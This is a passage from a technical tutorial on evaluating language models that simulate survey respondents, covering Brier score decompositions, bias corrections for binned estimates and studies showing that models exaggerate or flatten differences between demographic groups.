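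A model that forecast 90% for urban and 30% for rural residents would be ten points too high for both groups. All of its calibration error, 0.01, would be in the first term, and subtracting ten points from each forecast would turn it into the correct model. Kull and Flach prove that when a model misses the true total, shifting every forecast by the same amount to match that total always improves the Brier score. A developer who has access only to published totals can make this correction, but it does not improve the reversed and exaggerating models.

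#### Changing one part without the other

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) gives an example from human forecasters of calibration error falling without a comparable gain in resolution. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer, before and after a practice phase in which they saw an image classifier's predictions. One group of 100 saw cautious probabilities, which understated how accurate the classifier was. Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in this group, but did not improve in the groups that saw confident probabilities or plain yes-or-no labels. The cautious group's resolution rose slightly, from 0.058 to 0.068, but not clearly more than in the other groups. These participants had mostly learned to be less certain, with little sign that they had learned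 which cells to be less certain about.

Raising a language model's temperature is a similar change. It moves the forecast probabilities closer to an equal split but doesn't change which people share a forecast, so resolution stays the same. A temperature change like Jo's can therefore bring answer shares closer to the public's without making a model better at separating supporters from opponents.

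### Other scoring rules

Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended Murphy's split from the Brier score to every proper score for yes-or-no questions in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to questions with any finite number of answers. Every strictly proper score has an *entropy*, e(q) = s(q, q), which is the expected score from forecasting the true probabilities q, and a *divergence*, d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q), which is how much worse the expected score is when the forecast is p instead.

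The derivation follows the same route as before. Among people who received forecast P_k, the average score is s(P_k, f_k), which by definition equals e(f_k) + d(P_k, f_k). Now score the overall shares ō on the same people. The average is s(ō, f_k) = e(f_k) + d(ō, f_k). Expected scores are linear in the true probabilities, so averaging s(ō, f_k) over all the sets gives s(ō, ō), or e(ō). The average of e(f_k) is therefore e(ō) minus the average of d(ō, f_k), and the whole score is

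average score = e(ō) − average of d(ō, f_k) + average of d(P_k, f_k).

The terms are again uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. For the Brier score, e(ō) is ō(1 − ō) and each divergence is a squared difference, so the decomposition reduces to Murphy's formula.

With the logarithmic score, uncertainty is the entropy of the overall answers and resolution is the average of KL(f_k‖ō). Information theorists call this average the *mutual information* between the forecast and the answer. It is the reduction in uncertainty about a person's answer that comes from seeing the forecast. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the evenly split survey has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The correct model's forecasts supply 0.28 bits, which leaves a score of 0.72. The reversed model also supplies 0.28 bits but has a calibration error of 1.20, so it scores 1.92. (How much of the information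 in a persona a given model can use is a separate matter.)

The exaggerating model has an infinite logarithmic score because it gave zero probability to answers that 20 people chose. If it forecast 99% and 1% instead, its logarithmic score would be 1.34 bits, still worse than the average model's 1 bit, but its Brier score would be 0.196, better than the average model's 0.25. The two rules would then rank the models differently.

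Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and agree only in ranking the true probabilities first. Bröcker makes a related point about the two error terms: a model with less information can outrank a better informed one if its calibration is good enough. The choice of score matters a lot for language models because many of them put nearly all their probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is very large, whereas the Brier score on a yes-or-no question is at most 1 for any person.

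The scale of the Brier score also varies between papers. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which would double every number in the table of the four models. That version also generalises directly to questions with more than two options.

### Grouping loss and the limits of recalibration

Murphy's split shows that the average model has no resolution, but not how much it could have had. Kull and Flach's finer split shows this by comparing the forecast with the best one possible from the same description of the person.

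Let Q be the true probability of a "yes" among people who fit a particular description. In the survey, Q is 80% for urban residents and 20% for rural ones. People who receive the same forecast may have different values of Q, whose average within the set is f_k. Then

f_k(1 − f_k) = average of Q(1 − Q) + variance of Q within the set.

Putting this into the second line of Murphy's derivation gives

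score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

*Grouping loss* is the variance of Q among people with the same forecast, averaged over all forecasts. It is the loss added by treating people alike when their descriptions show that they differ. *Irreducible loss*, the average of Q(1 − Q), is the score of a model that makes perfect use of the description. Kull and Flach prove the same three-way split for every strictly proper score, with divergences in place of squared differences.

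| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Correct | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reversed | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Exaggerating | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |

The average model's missing resolution of 0.09 appears here as grouping loss. The model gives one forecast to people whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%, and those probabilities have a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. Resolution and grouping loss always add to the variance of Q over the whole population, which is the most resolution any model could get from the description.

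A model can also have both kinds of avoidable loss at once. In Kull and Flach's worked example of eight cases with two attributes, the model bases its forecasts on the first attribute, while the true probability depends on the second. On the single-probability scale, its Brier score is 0.25, the same as the average model's, but only 0.031 of that is grouping loss. Calibration error accounts for another 0.031, and the remaining 0.188 is irreducible.

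#### Why recalibration cannot restore lost differences

*Recalibration* replaces each forecast with a corrected one, usually after comparing past forecasts with real answers. For example, a model's "100%" might be corrected to 80%. The correction depends only on the original forecast, so two people with the same original forecast also get the same corrected one. The average model forecasts 50% for all 100 people, so any recalibration rule must give them all the same number. The best such number is still 50%, so the score stays at 0.25.

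Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the general result that the best recalibration replaces each forecast with how often the outcome occurred when that forecast was made. This eliminates calibration error but does not change grouping loss. To reduce grouping loss, a developer has to make the forecasts use more of the description, for instance by training the model on the answers of people with different attributes.

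The exaggerating model is easy to repair. Replacing its 100% forecasts with 80% and its 0% forecasts with 20% makes it identical to the correct model. Repairing the reversed model requires swapping its 20% and 80% forecasts. Many recalibration methods can't do this, because they never put a higher original forecast below a lower one. That restriction preserves a model's ranking of people, which is sensible when the ranking is right. Under this restriction, the best rule for the reversed model changes both forecasts to 50%. This removes the calibration error but also the resolution, which makes the model identical to the average model.

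#### What the description leaves out

How much of the score is irreducible depends on the description available of each person. Suppose the survey had also asked about car ownership, and all 25 urban residents without a car supported the policy, compared with 15 of the 25 who had one. Suppose also that support was 0% and 40% in the two corresponding groups of 25 rural residents. The correct model would still forecast 80% for urban residents and 20% for rural residents, and its Brier score would still be 0.16. Of that, 0.04 would be grouping loss, because the model gives the same forecast to people with different true probabilities, such as the urban residents at 100% and 60%. Only the remaining 0.12 would be irreducible.

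Whether a model makes full use of what can be known about people depends on which facts the evaluator counts. A model can have no grouping loss with respect to region and still give very different people the same forecast. For this reason, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a further level to the split, separating the differences that the recorded attributes miss from the randomness that would remain even with complete knowledge.

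Grouping loss is also harder to measure than resolution, which requires only the frequency of each answer among people with the same forecast. Grouping loss requires the true probability for every description, and a survey may contain just one person with a particular combination of age, region, party, education and income. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) prefers a coarser split partly because it avoids having to estimate these probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model to approximate them, though any errors in that model carry over into the estimate of grouping loss. Resolution can also be mismeasured, because chance differences between small groups of people make it look higher than it is.

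### Equal resolution can mean unequal value

Resolution reduces everything a model's forecasts reveal about people to a single variance. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* objects to this because two calibrated forecasters can have the same resolution but differ in how useful they are for a decision. Its counterexample concerns medical images, but the same numbers could describe a political campaign.

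Imagine 600 people, half of whom support a candidate. Forecaster A gives 100 people a 0% chance of being supporters, 400 people a 50% chance and 100 people a 100% chance. Forecaster B gives 300 people about 21% and 300 people about 79%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a resolution of 1/12, or 0.083, so their Brier scores are equal.

The campaign gains 1 point for each supporter it visits and loses a fixed amount for every visit. It does best to visit everyone whose probability of support is above that amount. The table gives its net total of points.

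| Cost of a visit | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of a point | 175 | 162 |
| 1/2 of a point | 50 | 87 |

When visits are cheap, A is better because the campaign skips only the 100 people who are certain not to be supporters. With B, it skips 300 people, 63 of whom are supporters. When visits are expensive, the 400 people at 50% are not worth the cost of visiting, so A offers only 100 profitable visits, while B offers 300.

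One calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every possible cost exactly when its forecasts are a spread-out version of the other's with the same mean. This condition comes from the work of the statistician David Blackwell. The correct model's 20% and 80% are a spread-out version of the average model's 50%, so the correct model is at least as good whatever a visit costs. Neither A's forecasts nor B's are a spread-out version of the other's with the same mean, so no single ranking of the two can hold for every decision.

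The objection limits what resolution can be used for, but it doesn't make resolution arbitrary. For a calibrated forecast q and a visit cost t, the gain is q − t when q is above t and zero otherwise. Averaged over all costs from 0 to 1, this comes to q²/2. Averaging over people as well gives

average gain per person = ½ (resolution + ō²).

Resolution therefore ranks calibrated forecasters by their average usefulness when every cost is equally likely. That is a reasonable summary for a general benchmark whose designers don't know how people will use the model. A campaign that knows what a visit costs should instead calculate the gain at that cost.

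All of this assumes calibrated forecasts. A campaign that acts on a miscalibrated model's forecasts without correcting them can lose much of the benefit of the model's resolution. In the original survey of 100 people, where each visit subtracts half a point, a campaign using the correct model visits the 50 urban residents and gains 40 − 25 = 15 points. With the reversed model, it visits the 50 rural residents and loses 15. The exaggerating model does as well as the correct one here, because both select the same people. If each visit subtracts only a tenth of a point, everyone is worth visiting, and the campaign gains 40 points with the correct model. It gains only 35 with the exaggerating model, which assigns rural residents zero probability of support, so the campaign never visits the ten rural supporters.

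## Estimating calibration and resolution from survey data

The scores of the average, correct, reversed and exaggerating models come from a population with known shares. A real survey covers only a sample, and chance differences among the people sampled usually make both resolution and calibration error look larger than they are.

Separating calibration from resolution usually requires a record of each person's answer, survey weight and the facts the model receives about them. National totals can't be used for this, and a published table of answers by region is enough only if the model receives nothing but the region. It can't be used to test a model whose personas combine region with age and education, and pollsters rarely publish answers for such combinations. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had to use Pew's individual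 records to calculate the answers of 1,791 groups defined by up to three attributes, such as Black Republicans.

### The choice of bins

A model given detailed personas may make a different forecast for almost every respondent. Evaluators who use Murphy's split therefore usually group similar forecasts into *bins*, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate the share of "yes" answers in each.

The choice of bins doesn't affect the Brier score of the original forecasts, but it can completely change the score's calibration and resolution terms. Suppose the correct model's forecasts differ very slightly from person to person but all stay close to 80% or 20%. The Brier score is still about 0.16.

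| Bins | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One for each region | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| One for each person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With one bin per person, the observed share in every bin is 0% or 100%, so the model falsely appears to separate supporters from opponents perfectly and to be badly calibrated. With a single bin, the measured resolution is zero, and the components no longer add up to the Brier score because the forecasts inside the bin differ. Sensible bins usually leave a much smaller gap. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) sorted ten years of forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden into ten bins, and the components added up to 0.0875, compared with a Brier score of 0.0868.

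Small changes to the bins can also change how well calibrated forecasts appear. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three plots show very different calibration. An evaluator should therefore fix the bins before looking at the answers.

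### Why the parts come out too large

Suppose the true share of "yes" answers is p in every bin, so the forecasts contain no information about who says yes. There are N people in K bins, with n_k people in bin k. The observed share f_k still varies around p by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/n_k. The estimated resolution is

Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)² = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − p)² − (ō − p)².

On average, each bin adds (n_k/N) × p(1 − p)/n_k = p(1 − p)/N to the sum on the right, which makes K p(1 − p)/N in total. The last term averages p(1 − p)/N, the variance of the overall share. Therefore

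expected false resolution = (K − 1) p(1 − p)/N.

For 1,000 evenly split answers in 50 bins, the false resolution is 49 × 0.25/1,000, or about 0.012. A real 22-point difference in support between two halves of the population would give the same resolution. With five bins, the false resolution is only 0.001.

Estimated calibration error is also too high. Even if every forecast is exactly right, the observed shares differ from the forecasts by chance, which adds K p(1 − p)/N, or 0.0125 in the example. Estimated uncertainty is too low by p(1 − p)/N, or 0.00025. The three errors cancel in the average score (−0.00025 − 0.01225 + 0.0125 = 0).

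Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that no method can remove these biases completely, and propose a correction that makes them smaller. It estimates the noise from the answers themselves:

c = Σ (n_k/N) × f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1) and u = ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1).

The corrected parts are

- calibration error − c
- resolution − c + u
- uncertainty + u.

They add up to the same total as before. In the example, c is about 0.0125 and u about 0.00025, which brings the expected resolution back to zero. The correction needs at least two people in a bin, so it can't fix an evaluation with one bin per person. Resolution can also come out too low, for instance when 2% of people say yes in one bin and 98% in the other, and the formula then raises it.

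Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets of 250 forecasts each. It reduced the bias in the estimates of resolution from 0.0032 to −0.0003, and in the estimates of calibration error from 0.0032 to −0.0012. But the corrected estimates of calibration error still had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across datasets, so an estimate from a single small survey can be far off even after correction. Corrected estimates can also be negative. Leaving them negative is best when averaging over many questions, because replacing them with zero brings back some of the bias.

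Many machine learning papers measure calibration by the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed shares. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that this measure is also too high. In the paper's illustration, a true gap of 1 percentage point appears as 2.5 points on average, while one of 4.5 points appears as 4.7. The bias is larger in smaller samples, so a model can look worse calibrated for a minority simply because fewer of its members took the survey.

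### Replacing bins with a monotone fit

Dimitriadis and colleagues choose the bins from the data, assuming that people with higher forecasts are at least as likely to say yes. Their method sorts people from lowest to highest forecast and starts with each person in a separate block. Whenever a block has a lower share of "yes" answers than the block before it, the method merges the two, repeating this until no such pair remains. The share in each block becomes the recalibrated forecast for everyone in it.

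| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibrated forecast | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.166, the recalibrated forecasts score 0.100, and forecasting the overall share (60%) for everyone scores 0.240. As in Siegert's version of Murphy's decomposition, calibration error is the first score minus the second, 0.166 − 0.100 = 0.066, and resolution is the third minus the second, 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140. Calibration error minus resolution plus the third score always equals the first score. Neither calibration error nor resolution can be negative, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins.

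The example also shows how optimistic the method is on small samples. It has concluded from two answers that people with forecasts of 60% or more always say yes. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* warns of this overfitting (2023) at the lowest and highest forecasts. If the forecasts are all different and unrelated to the answers, the expected false resolution is

p(1 − p) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/N.

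For 1,000 evenly split answers, this is 0.0016, much less than the 0.012 from 50 bins. For a subgroup of 50 people, it is 0.017.

Estimates of calibration error also depend on the formula. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) used 100,000 simulated insurance policies with a known calibration error of 1.227 thousandths. The difference in scores gave an estimate of 1.259, while the average distance between the original and recalibrated forecasts, which should be the same quantity, gave 0.993. Fitting the recalibration on some people and scoring it on others avoids the first error, but the parts can then be negative.

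A monotone fit can't reverse the order of the forecasts, so it gives the reversed model a resolution of 0 and a calibration error of 0.27, while Murphy's split gives 0.09 and 0.36. An evaluator who suspects that a model has a group's views backwards should therefore also use fixed bins.

Comparing two models on the same people doesn't require bins or a fit. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, split the difference between two Brier scores into

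- the difference in (average forecast − ō)²
- plus the difference in the variance of the forecasts
- minus twice the difference in their covariance with the answers.

Both models have the right average, but the exaggerating model's score is 0.04 higher, and therefore worse, than the correct model's. Its forecasts have 0.16 more variance, which raises the score by 0.16, and 0.06 more covariance with the answers, which lowers it by 0.12. These terms don't measure resolution, but they show why one model scores better than another.

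### More than two answer options

People who received the same forecast are harder to find when a question has more options. If a model rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, a yes-or-no question has 11 possible forecasts, while a question with five options has 1,001. A survey of 1,000 people would then have about one person per possible forecast. The expected false resolution, added up over the options, is (K − 1) Σ p_m(1 − p_m)/N, where K is the number of bins, N is the number of people surveyed, and p_m is the share choosing option m. It therefore grows in proportion to K − 1.

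The monotone fit doesn't carry over directly to questions with more than two options, because sets of percentages have no natural order from low to high. An evaluator can instead treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question, or split an ordered scale in two at each point (for example, "at least important" or not). But forecasts can be calibrated for each option separately and still be miscalibrated as a set.

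Estimates that combine different questions can also be arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that "option A" has no common meaning across unrelated questions, so its overall frequency depends on how the options are labeled, as do the score components calculated from it. They average the results over different ways of matching up the options. For surveys, it is simpler to split the score for each question separately and average the components.

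### Noise in the human answers

Comparisons of answer shares have a similar problem, because two samples of the same population never match exactly. With n people in each sample, the difference in the share choosing option k has variance 2p_k(1 − p_k)/n. Using the normal approximation, the expected total variation distance between the samples is

Σ √(p_k(1 − p_k)/(πn)).

Two samples of 100 people from an evenly split population differ by 5.6 percentage points on average. A perfect forecast has no sampling noise, so its expected distance from one such sample is 4.0 points, which is smaller by a factor of √2. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses the same idea to express model error as a survey sample size. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates of answer shares were about as accurate as a survey of 23 people.

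An evaluator who has individual records can measure sampling noise by dividing a group at random and comparing the halves. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found average distances between halves of 0.079 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. These are about twice the noise in the full sample, because each half has only half the people and both halves are noisy. GPT-4o mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, which are far too large for sampling noise to explain.

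Ignoring sampling noise can create false findings. In the same study, the model seemed to do worst on people with unusual combinations of attributes. Its average error for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was noise because the survey included few of them, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical groups. This subtraction is only approximate for total variation distance. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a second sample of 100 real people scored only 0.56 and 0.53 on two parts of the benchmark, so a language model could score higher than real people.

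#### Split-half checks

Splitting the sample in half also shows how high a prediction's correlation with the survey results could be. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' results across questions. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full sample is about 2r/(1 + r), and a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample's results at about the square root of that reliability. Average answers were very reliable, with r = 0.98. For differences by ideology, r was only 0.35, so the reliability is 0.52 and even a perfect model would reach only about 0.72. One model correlated better with half the sample (0.47) than the other half did (0.35), which is possible because a model's prediction has no sampling noise.

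Split halves can also give an estimate of the real variation between groups. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) keeps each respondent in the same half for every question and calculates the covariance between the halves' averages across societies. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so only the real differences contribute. About a fifth of the variance between societies turned out to be noise. The same method works for resolution, with bins in place of societies. (Split halves don't measure how consistently one person answers when asked twice.)

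#### Survey weights

Pollsters give some respondents more weight to make up for groups that are underrepresented. Murphy's split remains valid if weighted shares replace simple counts throughout, as Merkle and Hartman prove, but unequal weights increase the noise. A common approximation for the effective number of people is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

A sample of 50 people with a weight of 1 and 50 with a weight of 3 gives about as much information as 80 people with equal weights. Ferro and Fricker's formula counts everyone equally, so it will usually correct too little when the weights are very uneven.

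### A procedure for evaluators

1. Get individual records and divide the people, not their answers, at random into two halves. Use the first half to choose the prompt, the bins and any recalibration rule.
2. Collect a forecast for each person and question in the second half. If that is too expensive, use a sample of people, but calculate the human shares from everyone in the half. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly ran its models on about 100 respondents per question and took the human shares from the full dataset.
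3. Calculate the Brier score for each question, and compare it with the score from giving everyone the overall share found in the first half.
4. Split the score using the fixed bins, with Ferro and Fricker's correction, and again using the monotone fit. A large disagreement may mean that there are too few people or that some forecasts point the wrong way.
5. Shuffle the forecasts among the people several hundred times and repeat the split each time. Any resolution that remains after shuffling is false, so the average shows how much to expect by chance. This works for any number of options and any method of splitting.
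6. Resample people, keeping all of each person's answers together, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. Twenty answers from one person are not twenty independent observations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, resample whole articles for a similar reason, because their test has several questions about each one. The average of the resampled resolutions will usually be too high, since resampling adds more noise, so only the spread is useful.
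7. For any comparison of answer shares, report the distance between two random halves of the real respondents next to the model's distance.

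## Differences between groups and disagreement within them

The simplest way to go beyond overall shares is to compare a model's forecast for each group with the answers that group's members gave. A model can make groups too similar or too different, or show too little disagreement within each one. Researchers have found all three errors, sometimes in the same model.

### How the errors are related

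Let group g contain a share w_g of the population, and let Q_g be the share of its members who say yes. The algebra behind Murphy's split, with groups in place of forecast values, gives

ō(1 − ō) = Σ w_g (Q_g − ō)² + Σ w_g Q_g(1 − Q_g)

total disagreement = difference between groups + disagreement within groups.

In the survey of urban and rural residents, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The same equation holds for a model's forecasts. If the model has the right overall share on a yes-or-no question, its total disagreement is also right, so exaggerating the differences between groups is the same error as understating the disagreement within them. The exaggerating model forecasts 100% and 0%, which raises the difference between groups to 0.25 and leaves no disagreement within them.

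The table adds a flattening model, which forecasts 60% support in the city and 40% in the countryside.

| Model | Difference between groups | Disagreement within groups | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80% / 20%) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average (50% / 50%) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Flattening (60% / 40%) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
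| Exaggerating (100% / 0%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The flattening and exaggerating models have the same Brier score and calibration error because both miss each group by 20 points. Only the first two columns show that they err in opposite directions. Recalibration can correct either model.

A single number can describe the whole range. Suppose a model has the right total but multiplies every group's distance from it by k, so that its forecast for group g is ō + k(Q_g − ō). It then misses by (k − 1)(Q_g − ō). If D is the true difference between groups, the score is

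uncertainty − D + (k − 1)²D = uncertainty − k(2 − k)D.

The average model has k = 0, the flattening model 1/3, the correct model 1, the exaggerating model 5/3 and the reversed model −1. The formula gives all five scores. A model with any k between 0 and 2 scores better than one that gives every group the overall share. Shrinking the differences between groups is therefore better than ignoring them, but more than doubling them is worse.

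When a model gets the total wrong, it can understate both the disagreement within groups and the difference between them. Suppose 80% of urban and 60% of rural residents support a policy, and a model always gives each group's most common answer. It forecasts 100% support in both groups, so disagreement within groups falls from 0.20 to 0 and the difference between them falls from 0.01 to 0. Always giving the most common answer exaggerates the difference between two groups when their majorities are opposed and removes it when their majorities agree.

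### Exaggerated differences

Some models more than double the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested two Claude and two Llama models on 26 questions about American attitudes and about values in 63 countries. In an analysis of how an organisation might choose a group to target, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. An organisation relying on them would have chosen the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the international questions, the models produced a split that did not exist among real people. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The larger models exaggerated differences at least as much as the smallest one did.

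*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with a version of the average model, using sales promotions in place of demographic groups. In 2010, 52 people in South Korea said which brand of instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under each of 12 promotions. Nobody had published the answers, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The ten models did the same task, using profiles of the respondents. The paper's version of the average model pooled the human answers from all 12 promotions and used that one distribution as the forecast for each.

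No model beat the baseline on the number of packs. The baseline's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.641 packs, compared with 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's average quantities correlated with the human averages across promotions (r = 0.768), so it partly predicted which offers sell more noodles. Qwen3-VL-8B came closer to the average quantities than any other model, but its distance from the full distribution was 1.810. Predicting the exact human average for every person in each promotion would have given a distance of 2.665.

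The best model clearly beat the baseline on brand choice, with a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.014 against 0.074. The results for quantity are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the promotions changed human answers only modestly, which favours a forecast that ignores them, and the baseline comes from the same answers that the researchers used for scoring.

#### Answers that follow the persona too closely

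A more detailed persona defines a narrower group, and the same split applies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. A regression predicted the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the respondents and for each model. The table gives the average variance relative to the human variance.

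| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by it | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The persona accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Both models' answers also varied far too little among people with similar personas. Gemini's total variance was nearly right, so comparing that alone would have hidden both errors.

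Noise in survey answers makes real people look less predictable than they are, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question three times did not restore the missing disagreement either, since the variation between its replies was only 12% of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained in real people.

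The models had to choose one answer each time. Ahnert and colleagues found that this method reproduces the spread of opinion within groups less well than asking for percentages, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that give percentages.

### Flattening and exaggeration in the same model

GPT-5-mini exaggerated some differences in this experiment and understated others. Personal values accounted for 35.1% of the variance in its answers and 7.2% in real people's, while country accounted for 3.7% in its answers and 6.0% in real people's. Country best predicted real people's views on whether governments should reduce income differences, but GPT-5-mini relied mainly on how much the persona valued equal treatment, which sounds more closely related to the question. These percentages are approximate because they divide the explained variance among overlapping attributes.

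The pattern also varied by question. On whether children should learn obedience, persona-driven variation in both models was more than five times the human level. On interest in politics, it was at most half the human level, because Gemini chose "quite interested" 80% of the time and GPT-5-mini 89%, compared with 33% of real people.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) argue that richer personas make flattening worse. In one 72-billion-parameter model, the average distance between internal representations of different personas fell by nearly 60% as they extended the personas from age and gender to much fuller descriptions. They also compared how much groups disagree in real life with how much the models' answers for those groups differed. The correlations were weak or negative, reaching −0.37 for GPT-4o on ratings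 of websites.

The second result is more relevant to opinion forecasts, because internal distances need not correspond to differences in answers. But a low correlation shows that the model put differences between the wrong groups, not that the differences were too small overall.

#### Why models might favour the most common answer

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) proposes that training pushes models towards the majority view. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd.) Suppose a share p_i of a group holds view i, and the model gives that view with probability q_i. The chance that its answer matches a random member's is Σ p_i q_i, which can't exceed the largest p_i. The model therefore maximises its expected matches by always giving the most common view.

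One study tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from the 2020 American National Election Studies. It divided people into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model put over 95% of their probability on one answer for about 80% of the groups. Real respondents were that united in about 40% of the groups. On immigration, three of the four models gave near-unanimous answers for almost every group, compared with about 30% of the groups in the survey. The human figures are probably too high, because the survey had only 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per group on average, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous.

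The proposed explanation is incomplete. Models first learn to continue text by minimising the logarithmic score, which is lowest when they give the true probabilities, so a push towards the majority would have to come from something else, such as later training that rewards a single good answer. That would fit Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models vary more when answering as individuals.

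Li and colleagues' own evaluation also uses the match probability to measure accuracy, but it is not a proper score. On abortion, with groups weighted by size, the true distribution of answers scores only 0.44, while GPT-4 scores 0.49 and always giving the most common answer scores 0.56. The measure therefore rewards the lack of disagreement that Li and colleagues criticise.

### Group forecasts must add up

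If forecasts for every group are right, adding them up in proportion to group size gives the right forecast for the population:

P(k) = Σ w_g P_g(k),

where P(k) is the share giving answer k. Survey results satisfy this condition automatically because the totals and the group results come from the same people. A language model answers each prompt separately, so its forecasts may not add up.

An evaluator who knows the group sizes can test the condition without any human answers. If the direct forecast for the population differs from the weighted sum by 30 points, at least one of them is wrong by 15 points or more. Doudkin's panels and direct questions disagreed in this way.

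Li and colleagues asked models the abortion question, first with no persona and then with personas of one to four attributes, and combined the answers using survey weights. With up to three attributes, the leading answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. With four attributes, the leading answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Half of the real respondents chose the first answer and under a quarter chose the second, so the most detailed personas produced the wrong leading answer.

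*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) introduces a weaker and a stronger version of the test. Models rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups of people, answering as men, as women and as an average person. The weaker version requires the average person's rating to lie between the men's and the women's. If men give a claim 2 out of 6 and women give it 4, no mix of men and women can produce an average of 5. The stronger version requires the same mix of men and women to account for the average person's ratings of every claim on a topic.

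The researchers ran both tests on six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average person" prompt, 96 combinations in all. Only 12 combinations passed the weaker test on at least 80% of claims, and only two on at least 90%. A fixed mix was plausible in 19 of the 96. Some failures may be minor, because when men's and women's ratings are nearly equal, a tiny error puts the "average person" rating outside the range between them.

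Neumann and colleagues also checked whether gaps between men and women appeared where expected. Versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gap even on harmless statements such as "A circle is round", while GPT-4 produced no significant gap even on abortion. None of the nine models in this check met expectations on both kinds of claim.

Passing an adding-up test is weak evidence that the group forecasts are right. The average, correct, reversed and exaggerating models all pass perfectly, as does any model that gives everyone the same answer. Li and colleagues' models were more consistent on immigration than on abortion, probably because they gave nearly every group the same answer on immigration.

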